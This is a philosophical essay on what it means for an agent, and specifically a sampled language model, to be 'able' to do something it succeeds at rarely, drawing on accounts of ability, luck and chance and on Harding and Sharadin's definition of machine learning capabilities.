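| S has the option of doing A | Rolling a six with a fair die | A rare correct answer to one question in one wording |
| S has the option of doing A with control | A learner parking in one easy space | Correct answers practically every time to that one wording |
| S generally has the option of doing A | Rolling a number below six, on any day | Some chance of a correct answer in any wording |
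| S generally has the option of doing A with control | An experienced driver parking almost anywhere | Correct answers practically every time in any wording |

The match isn't exact, because repeated sampling measures a rate of success and Kikkert denies that such a rate is control. Someone who rolls a die repeatedly will get a number below six about 83% of the time without controlling the result. A model could in principle do well on repeated samples without control too, if the question were easy enough to guess. This worry mostly disappears for questions with long, specific answers, since blind luck wouldn't produce such answers at a high rate.

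The table also shows one way the success view can accommodate the Success principle. Kikkert reports that, for Jaster, success in a single situation can be enough for an ability on an occasion, but never for a general ability. Jaster can therefore accept that the model was able to solve the problem on attempt 612 and deny only that this shows what the model can generally do.

### Thirty per cent

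Every account that requires a rate has to say how high the rate must be, and the same rate can be enough for one task but too low for another. A professional baseball player who gets a hit in 30% of his at-bats is one of the best batters in the league, and he clearly can hit professional pitching. A mathematician who proved 30% of the unsolved conjectures she took on would be exceptional. But a pupil who gets 30% of two-digit additions right can't yet add two-digit numbers.

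No single required success rate gives all three verdicts. Kenny's card example adds to the difficulty, because a player asked to draw a red card succeeds 50% of the time. Any required rate high enough to imply that he lacks this ability also implies that the best batters can't hit.

The chance of succeeding blindly doesn't explain the pattern either. Sums of two-digit numbers run from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possible answers and a blind guess is right about 0.6% of the time. The pupil does more than 50 times better than that, so his success isn't luck, but his rate is still too low for us to say he can do the sums. The card player's 50% is exactly what blind drawing gives. We can compare a success rate with chance to tell whether the success comes from the agent, but whether the rate is high enough for us to say "can" is a separate question.

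On Jaster's account, the conversational context sets how high an agent's success rate must be for her to count as having an ability, much as it sets how tall someone must be to count as "tall". The difficulty of the task is an obvious influence on this threshold. According to Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, making 40% of three-point shots in basketball games is a great rate, and a player who wants to achieve it should be making about 80% alone in a gym. The same player, with the same skill, can make 80% in practice and 40% in games, and nobody would call her half as able during games.

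Comparison with others seems to belong to "good at" more than to "can". Measuring difficulty by what other people achieve would explain why 30% is excellent at the plate and poor in arithmetic. But it would also mean that if every other batter improved until 60% was ordinary, our batter would lose the ability to hit while his swing, eyesight and results stayed the same. Such comparison would be an especially unstable basis for claims about what language models can do, because the models they would be compared with change so quickly.

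The success rate needed to say that someone can do something also depends on how bad a failure would be for the person relying on the claim. A 95% chance of a soft landing is a reason to say that a trainee can't yet land a plane, but a 95% chance of a fluffy omelette is more than enough to say that she can make one.

Another possible standard is the rate we'd expect from somebody who goes about the task in the right way. Anybody who has learned to carry the one gets nearly all two-digit sums right, so a rate of 30% is strong evidence that the pupil hasn't learned the procedure or is applying it badly. Even the best technique for hitting a baseball fails most of the time, because the ball arrives fast and the pitcher is trying to deceive the batter. A batter who succeeds 30% of the time may therefore have as much ability as a batter can have. This standard makes sense of all three verdicts,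 and it doesn't change when competitors improve. It is hard to apply to a new theorem, though, because nobody knows what rate the right approach would give.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about Lewis's and Kratzer's views, on which the standard for ability varies with the conversation. It may be fine for the sentence "Jane can ride her bike" to vary with context, but it is odd to think that what Jane is able to do depends on the interests of the people discussing her.

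A defender of the success view can fairly reply that the proportion of situations in which an agent succeeds is a fact about the agent, and that speakers decide only how high it must be for "can" to apply. Similarly, a man's height doesn't depend on anyone's interests, though whether we call him tall does. For people this reply is incomplete, because context also determines which situations are relevant, and so which proportion we are talking about. Shepherd accepts this and denies that an agent has any basic level of control. The same person might succeed in 80% of one set of circumstances and 26% of another, and an average over both would hide the reason for the difference. A model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings is simpler, because the relevant draws are settled and there is one success rate. Two speakers who agree on that rate but disagree about whether the model "can" do the task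 disagree about how high the rate must be.

### Rare success and luck

A success rate of one in a thousand falls below nearly any threshold, but a success at that rate isn't necessarily a fluke. Shepherd and Kirley each supply some of the reasons.

In Shepherd's example, Frankie is a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard with his usual ungainly motion, and hits a home run, as he intended. Shepherd measures Frankie's control by holding this intention fixed and varying the circumstances a little. The ball might come in one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's arms might be slightly more tired. Frankie's degree of control is the proportion of these cases in which he still hits a home run, and it is close to zero.

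This is also a rate, but it doesn't rule out every rare success along with Frankie's. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds 4% of the time and asks whether her successes come about in a different way from her failures. If they do, we should calculate a separate rate for each route. If they don't, the agent is doing the same sensible thing every time and it usually doesn't work. Her successes owe something to luck, but there is nothing wrong with how she produces them. Shepherd says that sometimes the best she can do is "put herself in a position to succeed".

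The reply is incomplete, because Frankie also does the same thing every time. Shepherd's own definition requires that the route taken lead to success "with sufficient frequency", so the threshold problem returns, and it isn't obvious that 4% is enough. The difference between the two agents is clearer in another part of his account, which measures how close an attempt comes to what the agent intended. His dart player Bill hits the bullseye with 11 throws out of 100, and lands 46 within an inch of it and 82 within five inches. Frankie's other swings, as Shepherd describes him in practice, are more likely to hit the tee than the ball. Bill's misses therefore show a degree of control that Frankie's don't.

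We can look at the model's 999 failures in the same way. If many of them are proofs that go wrong at a single step, the one correct proof is the top of a distribution like Bill's. If they are unrelated arguments that share nothing with the correct proof, the success looks more like Frankie's home run, although a valid 500-token proof is far too specific to come from luck alone.

Kirley approaches the question through surprise. His main case, from Donald Davidson, is a man who writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies but not confident that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. Kirley rejects some philosophers' view that if the man has only one try and succeeds, he is as lucky as a lottery winner. The two may be equally surprised, but pressing hard is a sensible way to make ten copies, and the man could do it again in similar circumstances, whereas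 the lottery winner has no sensible way to win. Kirley reserves "fluky" for successes like the lottery winner's, in which it makes no sense to call the choice of method or its execution clever or stupid in light of the goal.

Surprise in Kirley's sense depends on the agent's confidence, not on how often she succeeds. A dancer with stage fright may be astonished to complete a step that she nearly always completes. So his argument doesn't directly show that rare successes can be free of flukiness. But his test still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on frequency. Wins in the die game are fluky even though they come five times in six. A proof that a model produces once in a thousand samples can pass the test, since each step can be a good or a bad way to reach the conclusion, and we can judge this from the text without deciding what the model knows. A correct guess at a number from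 0 to 999 is just as rare, but it fails the test.

One of Kirley's cases is harder to classify. Peter is playing chess against the clock and remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate, but not which. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. Kirley says that Peter was lucky to choose correctly and so didn't checkmate his opponent intentionally. Kirley adds that Peter is much closer to knowing how to force checkmate than someone who has no idea what the procedures are.

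The model is often in a position like Peter's. In the geometry problem that yields only to a reflection, it opens with the reflection 1% of the time. Suppose that it completes the proof in 10% of those attempts. Then

$$p = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

and the success rate of one in a thousand is really two rates. The random draw chose the opening, and if the model's scores don't favour the reflection for any reason connected with the problem, the choice was as arbitrary as Peter's. What came after was a hard task done in the right way, at about the rate at which Bill hits bullseyes. Another model might open with the reflection every time and finish the proof once in a thousand attempts. It has the same $p$, but it reliably finds the idea and can hardly ever carry it through. Shepherd's advice to separate the attempts by route would tell these models apart, and so would reading their failures.

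## What speakers say about ability and chance

Arguments about golfers, card players and lucky batters all rely on what people would be willing to say about them. Philosophers of language have examined such judgements more closely, mostly in connection with the Success principle:

$$\text{S tries to do A and S does A} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{S is able to do A}$$

The usual evidence for the Success principle is that some sentences sound contradictory, such as "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it." The principle explains why. If succeeding implies being able, anyone who thinks Susie might succeed has to think she might be able to, and the second half of the sentence denies that. If "can" required control or reliable success, the sentence should sound fine, since a child with neither may still get lucky.

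Mandelkern frames the dispute as only about ability on a particular occasion, such as whether Susie can hit the bullseye with this throw or, in our example, whether the model can solve the problem on this attempt.

### Between true and false

In *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2022), Boylan rejects the Success principle but accepts two related principles. Under the first, which he calls Past Success, if a terrible darts player has just hit the bullseye, we have to concede that he was able to hit it on that throw. The second is that "can't" entails "won't", because "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" is absurd.

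Boylan's counterexample to Success is a poor darts player who never misses the board but regularly hits the half he isn't aiming for. He knows before he throws that he will hit one half or the other. By the Success principle, he can hit whichever half he is going to hit, so either he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom. Boylan thinks that neither is true before the throw. If we divide the board into a million numbered regions, the player is still sure to hit one of them, so the principle implies that there is a particular tiny region he can hit, which is hard to believe of a poor player.

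It is hard to keep "can't entails won't" while giving up Success, the principle that doing A entails being able to do A, because each is the contrapositive of the other. Boylan separates them by allowing some sentences to be indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. On his definition, an inference is valid if it never leads from a true sentence to one that isn't true. The step from "he will hit the top" to "he can hit the top" is invalid because it may lead from a true sentence to an indeterminate one. The step from "he can't" to "he won't" never leads from a true sentence to one that isn't true, so it is valid.

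The indeterminacy in Boylan's account comes from an old idea that some claims about the future are not yet true or false. If a ruler is going to toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight, Aristotle's followers would say this of "there will be a sea battle tomorrow". Once the battle has taken place, though, we say that the prediction was right. On Boylan's account, "S can do A" is true if some action open to S settles that S does A, false if every action open to S settles that S doesn't, and indeterminate otherwise. An expert with one shot that always works can hit the bullseye, and a player so bad that every throw misses the board can't. For a player in between, whose throws might or might not hit the bullseye, the claim is indeterminate until the dart lands.

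On this account, "the model can add two and two on this attempt" would be indeterminate under plain sampling even if the model fails only once in a million samples, because no prompt guarantees a right answer. Boylan considers a similar case, in which "I can pick you up from work" seems true although the car might break down. He explains that in normal conversation we hold fixed that it won't. We could likewise ignore a one-in-a-million failure, but we would then need to say how rare a failure must be for us to ignore it.

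Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* (2022), treats control as a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Liam will miss another rent payment" presupposes that he has already missed one. If he hasn't, it seems wrong either to assert or to deny the sentence. According to Santorio, "S is able to do A" asserts only that S does A in some relevant world, as in the possibility account. But it presupposes that in any relevant world where S does A, some state of S is enough to bring it about, given suitable background conditions. An expert's intention to throw is enough for a hit, provided that nobody pushes her and the wind doesn't gust. A novice's isn't, so on this account "The novice is able to hit the target" is neither true nor false.

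His evidence includes a fair lottery in which Ava holds one ticket. Both "Ava is able to win the lottery" and "Ava is unable to win the lottery" sound odd. He also thinks that "can" and "able" differ. A speaker can say "Ava can hit the bull's eye on this throw" and add that beginners are sometimes lucky, but "is able to" sounds wrong there. His condition concerns causes and applies even to steel, which can be able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, so it doesn't exclude language models. But a model that is right once in a thousand samples would be neither able nor unable to solve the problem on the next sample, unless the random draw itself counts as a background condition.

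Mandelkern classes Boylan's view as a presupposition theory too. Boylan himself treats that as only one of three possible sources of the indeterminacy.

French gives some reason to doubt how much weight Past Success can bear. It has two past forms where English has only "was able to". "Luc a pu soulever la valise" implies that Luc lifted the suitcase, while "Luc pouvait soulever la valise" leaves open whether he did. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, add that the first form also presupposes that he tried. English speakers may therefore mean little more by "Susie was able to hit it" than that she tried and hit it. If so, people's readiness to say it after a lucky hit isn't strong evidence that she had the ability before the throw. The same applies to saying that the model "was able to" solve the problem on attempt 612. Santorio has a similar doubt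 about Boylan's evidence.

### The chance that Susie can

Mandelkern thought that judgements about whether people are able to do things they might fail at had reached a deadlock, so he asked instead how likely it is that they are able to. In one example, Susie will throw a dart at 3 pm. It seems clearly true that she might be able to hit the bullseye, and if someone asks for the chance that she will be able to, the obvious answer is 0.1%. Ginger has made 10% of her free throws over the last few weeks, so there is a 10% chance that she can make one now. If a pianist called Ludwig would play Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata without an error 20% of the time, there is a 20% chance that he can do so at his audition. Alice is about to draw a card from a shuffled pack, and there is a 50% chance that she can draw a red one.

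Perhaps people who answer 0.1% are just reporting the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye. Mandelkern replies with cases where the two numbers differ. If there is only a 50% chance that Susie throws at all, the chance that she will hit the bullseye at 3 pm falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can stays at 0.1%. Suppose Ginger is on the bench, and there is a 20% chance that the coach will choose her to take a free throw. The chance that she makes one is then

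$$0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$$

or 2%, but if the coach asks an assistant for the chance that Ginger can make it, the answer is still 10%. Mandelkern's Hindi informant gave these same two figures for a past-tense version, and informants for French agreed.

From such cases Mandelkern draws a general rule, which he calls the Agentive Thesis:

$$P(\text{S can do A}) = P(\text{S does A} \mid \text{S tries to do A})$$

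The vertical bar means "given that". The rule holds for all four people above, and other accounts of ability give quite different numbers.

| Account of "can" | Susie's bullseye | Ginger's free throw | Alice's red card |
|---|---|---|---|
| S does A in some relevant world | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S has control over doing A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| S succeeds at least 90% of the time | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Control is a presupposition | 0%, or no sensible answer | 0%, or no sensible answer | 0%, or no sensible answer |
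| If S tried, S would succeed | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

The zeros follow from the law of probability that a claim can't be more probable than anything it entails. If being able to hit the bullseye entails having control over hitting it, and we are certain that Susie has no such control, then the probability that she is able to hit it is zero. The same argument applies if ability requires a certain success rate. Once we know Ginger's rate is 10%, we know whether it meets the requirement, so the probability that she is able to score must be 0% or 100%. Lowering the requirement to 0.1% wouldn't help, because we could imagine a child worse at darts than Susie who falls below it.

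The possibility account errs in the other direction, because we are practically certain that Susie hits the bullseye in some possible world. Its defenders might reply that any chance of success is enough for "can". In *Deterministic Chance*, Eagle (2011) closely ties claims about chance to claims with "can". He thinks the connection is arguably a platitude, although the meanings of both words shift with context. Mandelkern agrees that "able" is sometimes used this way. "This black hole is able to absorb that galaxy" seems to mean only that the laws of physics and the properties of the two objects allow it. But he doesn't think we have this use in mind when we ask whether Susie can hit a bullseye.

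To test the presupposition theory, Mandelkern considers questions like "What's the chance that Liam will miss another payment?", asked about someone who has never missed one. Such a question seems either confused or to have the answer zero. The question about Susie isn't confused, and its answer isn't zero. If we ignored the presupposition, only bare possibility would remain, and the answer would be 100%.

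This objection seems weaker against Boylan's own view, on which "can" claims become settled in much the same way as claims about the future. Everyone gives "this coin will land heads" a probability of 50%. Philosophers who think that sentence is indeterminate until the coin lands already have to explain the 50%, and their explanation may also cover the 0.1% for Susie.

The numbers also support the Success principle. If succeeding entails being able, the probability that a person can do something should be at least as high as the probability that they try and succeed, and it is in each case. Mandelkern also uses the numbers to explain the card example in a new way. Kenny thought it was false that he could draw a red card and false that he could draw a black one. Mandelkern thinks one of these claims is true of Alice, but nobody is in a position to assert either because each has a probability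 of only 50%.

Mandelkern concludes that some form of the conditional analysis is right, given a suitable understanding of "if". Lewis's theory requires success in all the most similar situations, so "if Susie tried, she would succeed" would have no chance of being true. But we give "if someone flips the coin, it will land heads" a probability of 50%, and Mandelkern rejects theories of "if" that can't explain this. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, the conditional is about the single situation that would come about if Susie tried, and we can't say in advance whether she succeeds there. The conditional analysis then sets no required success rate, and the model's success probability $p$ becomes the probability that "it can" is true.

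### Elevators, buttons and spells

Mandelkern admits that his rule has exceptions, and he considers some of them decisive against the simple conditional analysis. Susie gets into an elevator whose wires for the second and third floors are crossed. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will end up on the third, so the rule gives a probability of zero that she can go to the second. But she can get there by pressing the button for the third. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, paying attention to his breathing would make it abnormal.

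For these cases, he falls back on the revised conditional analysis of 2017, which also counts what S would do by trying to do something else. If David played the piano for a few minutes, for example, he would breathe normally. The rule then applies only as a default, in cases where trying to do A is the only relevant way of doing it.

The revision also explains why some questions seem to have two answers. Suppose Louise has enough money for one of a thousand lottery tickets. The chance that she can win is one in a thousand if her options are buying a ticket or not buying one. It is 100% if her options include buying each particular ticket, because one of those purchases would win. *Ability vs. control* (Mandelkern 2024) gives a similar example with 100 buttons, where button 77 disarms a bomb and the rest set it off. Lucie doesn't know which button disarms it. In one sense she can obviously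 disarm the bomb, because she can press button 77, but in another she almost certainly can't.

This flexibility allows too many answers. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on the autopilot, and he doesn't know which. If his options are to press one of the ten or to press none, the chance that he can engage the autopilot is 10%. If they include each button separately, it is 100%. Both answers seem natural. But if his options are to press an odd button or an even one, the chance is 20%, because the right button is one of five in its group. If we pair neighbouring buttons, it is 50%. Nobody hears the question in those last two ways. Mandelkern suggests that we always divide actions either as finely or as coarsely as possible, and admits that this is very vague.

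His two-deck case is harder to dismiss. Ann may draw a card from either of two full decks, and the question is whether she can draw a club without looking. If her options are to draw from the first deck or from the second, the revised analysis gives the chance that at least one of the draws would produce a club:

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac7{16}$$

That is about 44%, but people say 25%. Mandelkern replies that people also say 25% when asked directly for the chance that one of the decks would yield a club, so they may be miscalculating, or sentences with "if" may behave strangely. This could well be right, but it is awkward for an argument that depends on taking people's probabilities at face value in the other cases.

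Another problem comes from a story of Santorio's that Mandelkern repeats in the same seminar notes. Ben is a mediocre darts player, but his friend Camille is a magician who will cast a spell on his dart as soon as it leaves his hand, so he can't miss. By Mandelkern's rule, it is certain that Ben is able to hit the target. Yet in one sense "Ben is able to hit the target" sounds untrue, presumably because he would hit it only thanks to Camille's spell. A program that silently replaced a model's wrong answers with right ones would be like the spell, and most people would hesitate to credit the model with the results.

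### Weak and strong "can"

In *Ability, control, and chance*, a blog post written before Mandelkern's article, Schwarz (2021) explains the demand for control differently. He defends the possibility account but thinks "can" is ambiguous. Suppose Cyril doesn't know the first ten digits of pi. In a weak sense he can recite them, since he only has to say "three", "one", "four" and so on, which he is able to do. In a strong sense he can't, because he doesn't know which words to say. Schwarz calls the weak reading "effective" and the strong one "transparent". The control that the strong reading requires consists in knowledge. He accepts that in the weak sense he can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, because there are moves that would win.

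This fits Kenny's examples well. Kenny doesn't know which card is red or how to spell "seize", so in the strong sense he can't do either. It also raises a problem for Mandelkern, who argues that "able" has no reading on which we'd say there is no chance that someone is able to do something they might do. But "there's no chance that Cyril can recite ten digits of pi, though he might say them by accident" seems perfectly acceptable. Mandelkern could reply that the sentence concerns Cyril's general ability, since he never learned the digits. It isn't obvious how to tell whether people read it that way.

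Schwarz has doubts about his own account where chance is involved. The possibility account implies that a computer program that takes a text and prints a random string of symbols can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English. By the same reasoning, we can jump 30 metres into the air, because quantum mechanics gives this a tiny but non-zero probability. There is also a tiny chance that we would fail to leave the ground if we tried to jump, but nobody concludes from this that we can't jump ten centimetres. Schwarz considers ignoring worlds where something remarkable and very unlikely happens, but the account would then imply that a randomly thrown dart can hit any dull spot on the wall but not the bullseye. He isn't sure that is an improvement.

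Mandelkern's probabilities handle these cases better. We can be nearly certain that we can jump ten centimetres and that we can't jump 30 metres. The chance that UNIFORM can write a given 500-token proof on its next attempt is practically zero, but the possibility account puts it at 100%.

The two views nearly agree on another of Schwarz's examples. A machine fires darts in directions that look random, but a formula calculates each direction from the machine's present state. If pressing the machine's button in that state would produce a bullseye, Schwarz thinks that Bob, who is standing next to the button, can hit the bullseye. Most sampling software works like this machine because its draws come from a seed. The 0.1% is then the chance that a randomly chosen seed leads to a correct answer.

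### Whose judgements

Mandelkern describes the numbers for Susie, Ludwig and Ginger as his own intuitions, which match his informal polling. He doesn't say how many people he asked or what share of them agreed. One informant supplied the Hindi judgements.

There seems to be no controlled study in which ordinary speakers estimate the probability that someone is able to do something. One would be easy to design. Participants would read how often Susie hits the bullseye, then give the chance that she can hit it at 3 pm, with "zero" and "the question makes no sense" among the possible answers. Others would read a version in which she might not throw at all. The answers would show whether people distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, or whether some simply say that she can't.

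The nearest experimental evidence is about the word "intentionally". *Luck and Intentional Action* cites work by Ericson and colleagues (2023), who found that people judge one agent's success less intentional than another's when luck played a larger part in it, even if both agents had the same thoughts and aims. The paper's explanation is that people call a result intentional when the agent's desire for it seems to be a strong cause of it, and that luck makes this connection look weak and unreliable.

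So people care about control when they judge successes. But we can't conclude from the finding whether "able" requires control, since someone can hold that Susie was able to hit the bullseye but didn't hit it intentionally. This is Mele's distinction between simple ability and the ability to do something intentionally. People may resist saying "she can" partly because they hear it as "she can do it on purpose".

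### The next sample

We can apply Mandelkern's rule to a language model by again reading "if S tried" as "if someone gave S the problem". He treats machines in much the same way. If an elevator has a 70% chance of carrying 3,000 pounds when someone loads it, and a 30% chance of a snapped cord, he puts the probability that it is able to carry the load at 70%, and suggests that the sentence is about what happens if *you* try to make it carry the load. For the model, the rule gives:

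$$P(\text{the model can solve it on this attempt}) = p$$

Before attempt 613, there is a 0.1% chance that the model can solve the problem on that attempt, whether or not anyone runs it. Attempt 612 produced a correct proof, so the model could solve the problem on that attempt. Boylan agrees about attempt 612, but would say it is indeterminate whether the model can solve the problem on attempt 613 until the program has drawn its answer. On either view, the 999 failures don't show that the model was unable to solve the problem on attempt 612.

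By the same arithmetic, there is a 99.9% chance that the model *can't* solve the problem on attempt 613. That seems probable enough to assert, but people hesitate to say "it can't" while there is any chance that it will. They are just as reluctant to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, so their hesitation may have to do with when people assert things rather than with ability.

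On this view too, ability on an occasion amounts to little more than success. General ability is a separate matter, and Mandelkern thinks it very plausible that it involves control. The same sentence can be about either. "There is a 0.1% chance that the model can solve this problem" might mean that the model is known to be right once in a thousand samples. It might also mean that the speaker thinks it very unlikely that the model ever learned the necessary trick, but is sure that it will succeed every time if it did. The probability that the next sample is correct is 0.1% in both cases. Over a thousand samples, we'd expect about one correct answer in the first case but either none or a thousand in the second, where the 0.1% measures our ignorance about the model's general ability.

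## A reliability condition for machine learning models

People who test language models mostly want to know about general ability, which Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* UNIFORM, the program that draws its tokens blindly, comes from their paper. They consider claims like "Jian can hit a home run" and set aside claims about the next pitch, so they do not address Mandelkern's question about Susie's throw at 3 pm.

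They use "the model" to mean only the function that turns a string of tokens into scores. The wording of the prompt, the temperature, the rule for drawing tokens and the seed are background conditions, like the lighting in an exam room. A success probability of 0.001 therefore describes the model under one particular set of these conditions.

### One vase

They start from a naive protocol in which the tester picks one question and one set of background conditions and runs the model once. The tester concludes that the model has the ability if the answer is right and lacks it if the answer is wrong. In our example, this gives "can" on attempt 612 and "cannot" on attempt 611. The same fault appears when we test people. Suppose Kevin claims that he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, and we hand him a single forgery. If he calls it a forgery, he may have recognized it or he may have guessed.

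This leads to their first requirement, reliability: other things being equal, the more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. The requirement doesn't say that a model with an ability must succeed often. One success in a thousand is weak evidence of ability, but it doesn't prove inability. They also want the successes to cover a range of questions, because one impressive, hand-picked example is very weak evidence.

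A second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his expertise whenever he is distracted or the room is dark. Language models are at least as sensitive to their circumstances. A model's score often rises when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for the reasoning before the answer, and a different sampling rule can also raise it. According to Harding and Sharadin, the capability stays the same in such cases and only the conditions for showing it improve.

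The remaining requirement, non-coincidence, rules out people and models that succeed reliably for the wrong reason. Kevin might be right about every vase we own because he has already seen them all with their labels. Or he might be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Both problems occur in language models. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote sentences for which the shortcuts give wrong answers. GPT-4 turned out to have memorised most of a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs.

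### What trying means for a model

Harding and Sharadin think most testers use a version of the possibility account, on which a model can do A if it reliably does A across questions in some background conditions. This account handles luck and poor conditions but not coincidence, so they add a conditional, as the conditional analysis does for people. On their definition, a model can do A if and only if, in some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at A, then the model succeeds at A.

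As shorthand, they say that the model "tries" to do A when its output has this kind of explanation. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the word is accurate, so they avoid a long dispute about it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, answer several sceptical arguments against attributing a mind to language models, but they mostly discuss mental representations and say much less about dispositions to act.

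Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output has to change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and should still be 57 when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34".

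Suppose the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the user asks. The answer is again 57, and correct, but it will also be 57 when we replace 23 with 24. Repeating the requested number explains the output better than adding does, which we can confirm by changing the number in the instruction. In the other example, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to answer 57. The answer may well change for no good reason, for instance when we write "plus" instead of the plus sign.

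Trying doesn't require success, so a model whose sums are always one too high passes the test and counts as trying to add. Unfortunately, a model that multiplies also passes, because its answer to 23 + 34, which is 782, changes with the numbers and not with the wording. We have to follow their more general advice and look for changes that separate the rival explanations. If we ask for 24 + 33 instead, an adder still answers 57, while a multiplier's answer goes from 782 to 792. This change to the question leaves the correct answer the same, so the test should require the output to change only when the correct output does.

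Random sampling causes a bigger difficulty. The test compares one output with another, but a sampled model can give different outputs to the same prompt. The proof from attempt 612 would almost certainly not appear again on attempt 613, let alone if the prompt were reworded. Every rare success would then fail the test, however the model had reached it.

We can repair the test by comparing rates. A model that is adding should be right about as often when we reword the question, and its most frequent answer should change when we change the numbers. The model that picks a random whole number from 50 to 60 now fails, because it outputs 57 about once in 11 tries whether we ask for 23 + 34 or 24 + 34.

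### Discarding the non-attempts

The definition leads to a protocol for testing models:

1. Decide what counts as success at A, and collect many questions that test for it.
2. Run the model on every question under several sets of background conditions.
3. Check each output for trying, with a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail.
4. If there are background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, conclude that it can do A. If there are none, conclude that it can't.

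For a single question, we can see what the discarding does by splitting up the success probability:

$$p = t \times s + c$$

Here $t$ is the chance that a sample is an attempt, $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $c$ is the chance of a correct answer that isn't an attempt, such as a 57 that the model gave because the prompt required it. The protocol removes $c$ and leaves $s$ as the measure of ability.

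The split is useful when models refuse requests. Suppose a model declines 990 times in 1,000 and gets nine of the other ten right. Then $p$ is 0.009, but $s$ is 0.9. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, partly so that the models decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think that this training mostly lowers $t$ and leaves $s$ alone, so the model keeps the ability but seldom uses it. They also think that solved examples in the prompt raise $t$ and that asking for step-by-step reasoning raises $s$.

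Evaluators have begun to use the definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the formula that a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *Just aware enough* (2026), on testing artificial systems for awareness, uses the non-coincidence requirement to rule out memorisation and gaming of the test.

### One question, a thousand samples

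The definition requires reliability across questions, but the thousand samples in our example all answer the same question. If we treat the geometry problem as one of a family, we learn little from the samples until we also test the model on other problems in the family. We could instead treat solving this particular problem as its own ability since, as Harding and Sharadin note, the more specific an ability is, the fewer questions there are to test it with.

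The definition of narrow ability requires only that the model succeed under some background conditions, and the seed is one of those conditions. With the seed from attempt 612, the model solves the problem every time, so it has the narrow ability. The definition is then almost as permissive as the possibility account.

Having many questions prevents this. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each of ten similar problems. A given seed works for all ten with a probability of 1 in $10^{30}$, and a 64-bit seed has only about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, so there is almost certainly no seed that would do. For a single question, we have to rule that nobody may choose the seed, and apply the word "reliably" to the draws. The account then gives these verdicts on one question:

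| Case | Example | Correct in 1,000 | Does the model try? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and competent | Adding 23 and 34 | 990 | Yes | Can |
| Frequent but coincidental | Saying 57 because the prompt dictates it | 1,000 | No | No ability shown |
| Rare but competently reached | A valid 500-token proof | 1 | Yes | Can't, if most of the failures are attempts too |
| Rare and accidental | A random number from 0 to 999 that happens to be right | 1 | No | No ability shown |

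The model that says 57 on instruction succeeds more often than the one that adds, so a count of successes can't replace the test for trying. The rare proof is the most awkward case. It passes the test for trying, unlike the random number, but under the definition the model still lacks the ability because the other 999 attempts failed. The verdict depends entirely on how we interpret those failures.

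In the geometry problem, about ten samples in 1,000 open with the reflection, and one of them ends in a proof. If every serious argument counts as an attempt, the model succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts. If only arguments that use a reflection count, it succeeds in 10%. If only complete and valid proofs count, it succeeds in 100%, but that is cheating because it defines trying by success. Choosing the test in advance is meant to stop testers from adjusting it to the results. The choice between 0.1% and 10% is harder, but 0.1% seems the right figure for the ability to solve the problem, because the prompt asked for a proof and a failed argument from coordinates is still an attempt at one. The 10% measures the narrower ability to finish a proof that starts with the reflection.

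### A model that seldom tries

Discarding "I don't know" replies can also overstate a model's reliability. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" in 990 of 1,000 samples and offers a proof in the other ten, nine of them valid. Its developers may have trained it to be cautious, in which case it would still be right 90% of the time if the prompt insisted on an answer. But the model may instead give up whenever the opening it has sampled leads nowhere. The ten attempts would then be the samples with lucky openings, and insisting on an answer would mostly produce invalid proofs. The protocol gives 90% in both cases. To distinguish them, a tester would have to forbid "I don't know" and count the valid proofs again.

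Harding and Sharadin see part of this danger. They say that the evidence is better when the model tries more questions, and that we should be wary of crediting a model with an ability when it tries only a narrow range of questions. They also recommend reporting how often a model tries, because users care about that too.

Training might work so well that no prompt ever got a model to try to write hate speech. They think we would then want to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's man who can't bring himself to take a red sweet raises the same difficulty. They suggest borrowing the revised conditional analysis of 2017, which counts only actions that are practically available to the agent, and they measure an action's availability to a language model by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. This gives a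 clear meaning to a phrase that the 2017 paper left vague. It also brings back the rate that the discarding step removed, because an action that the model performs once in a thousand samples is hardly available to it.

### A problem solved only once

The definition doesn't set a numerical threshold for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin say only that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single situation may be cause for concern.

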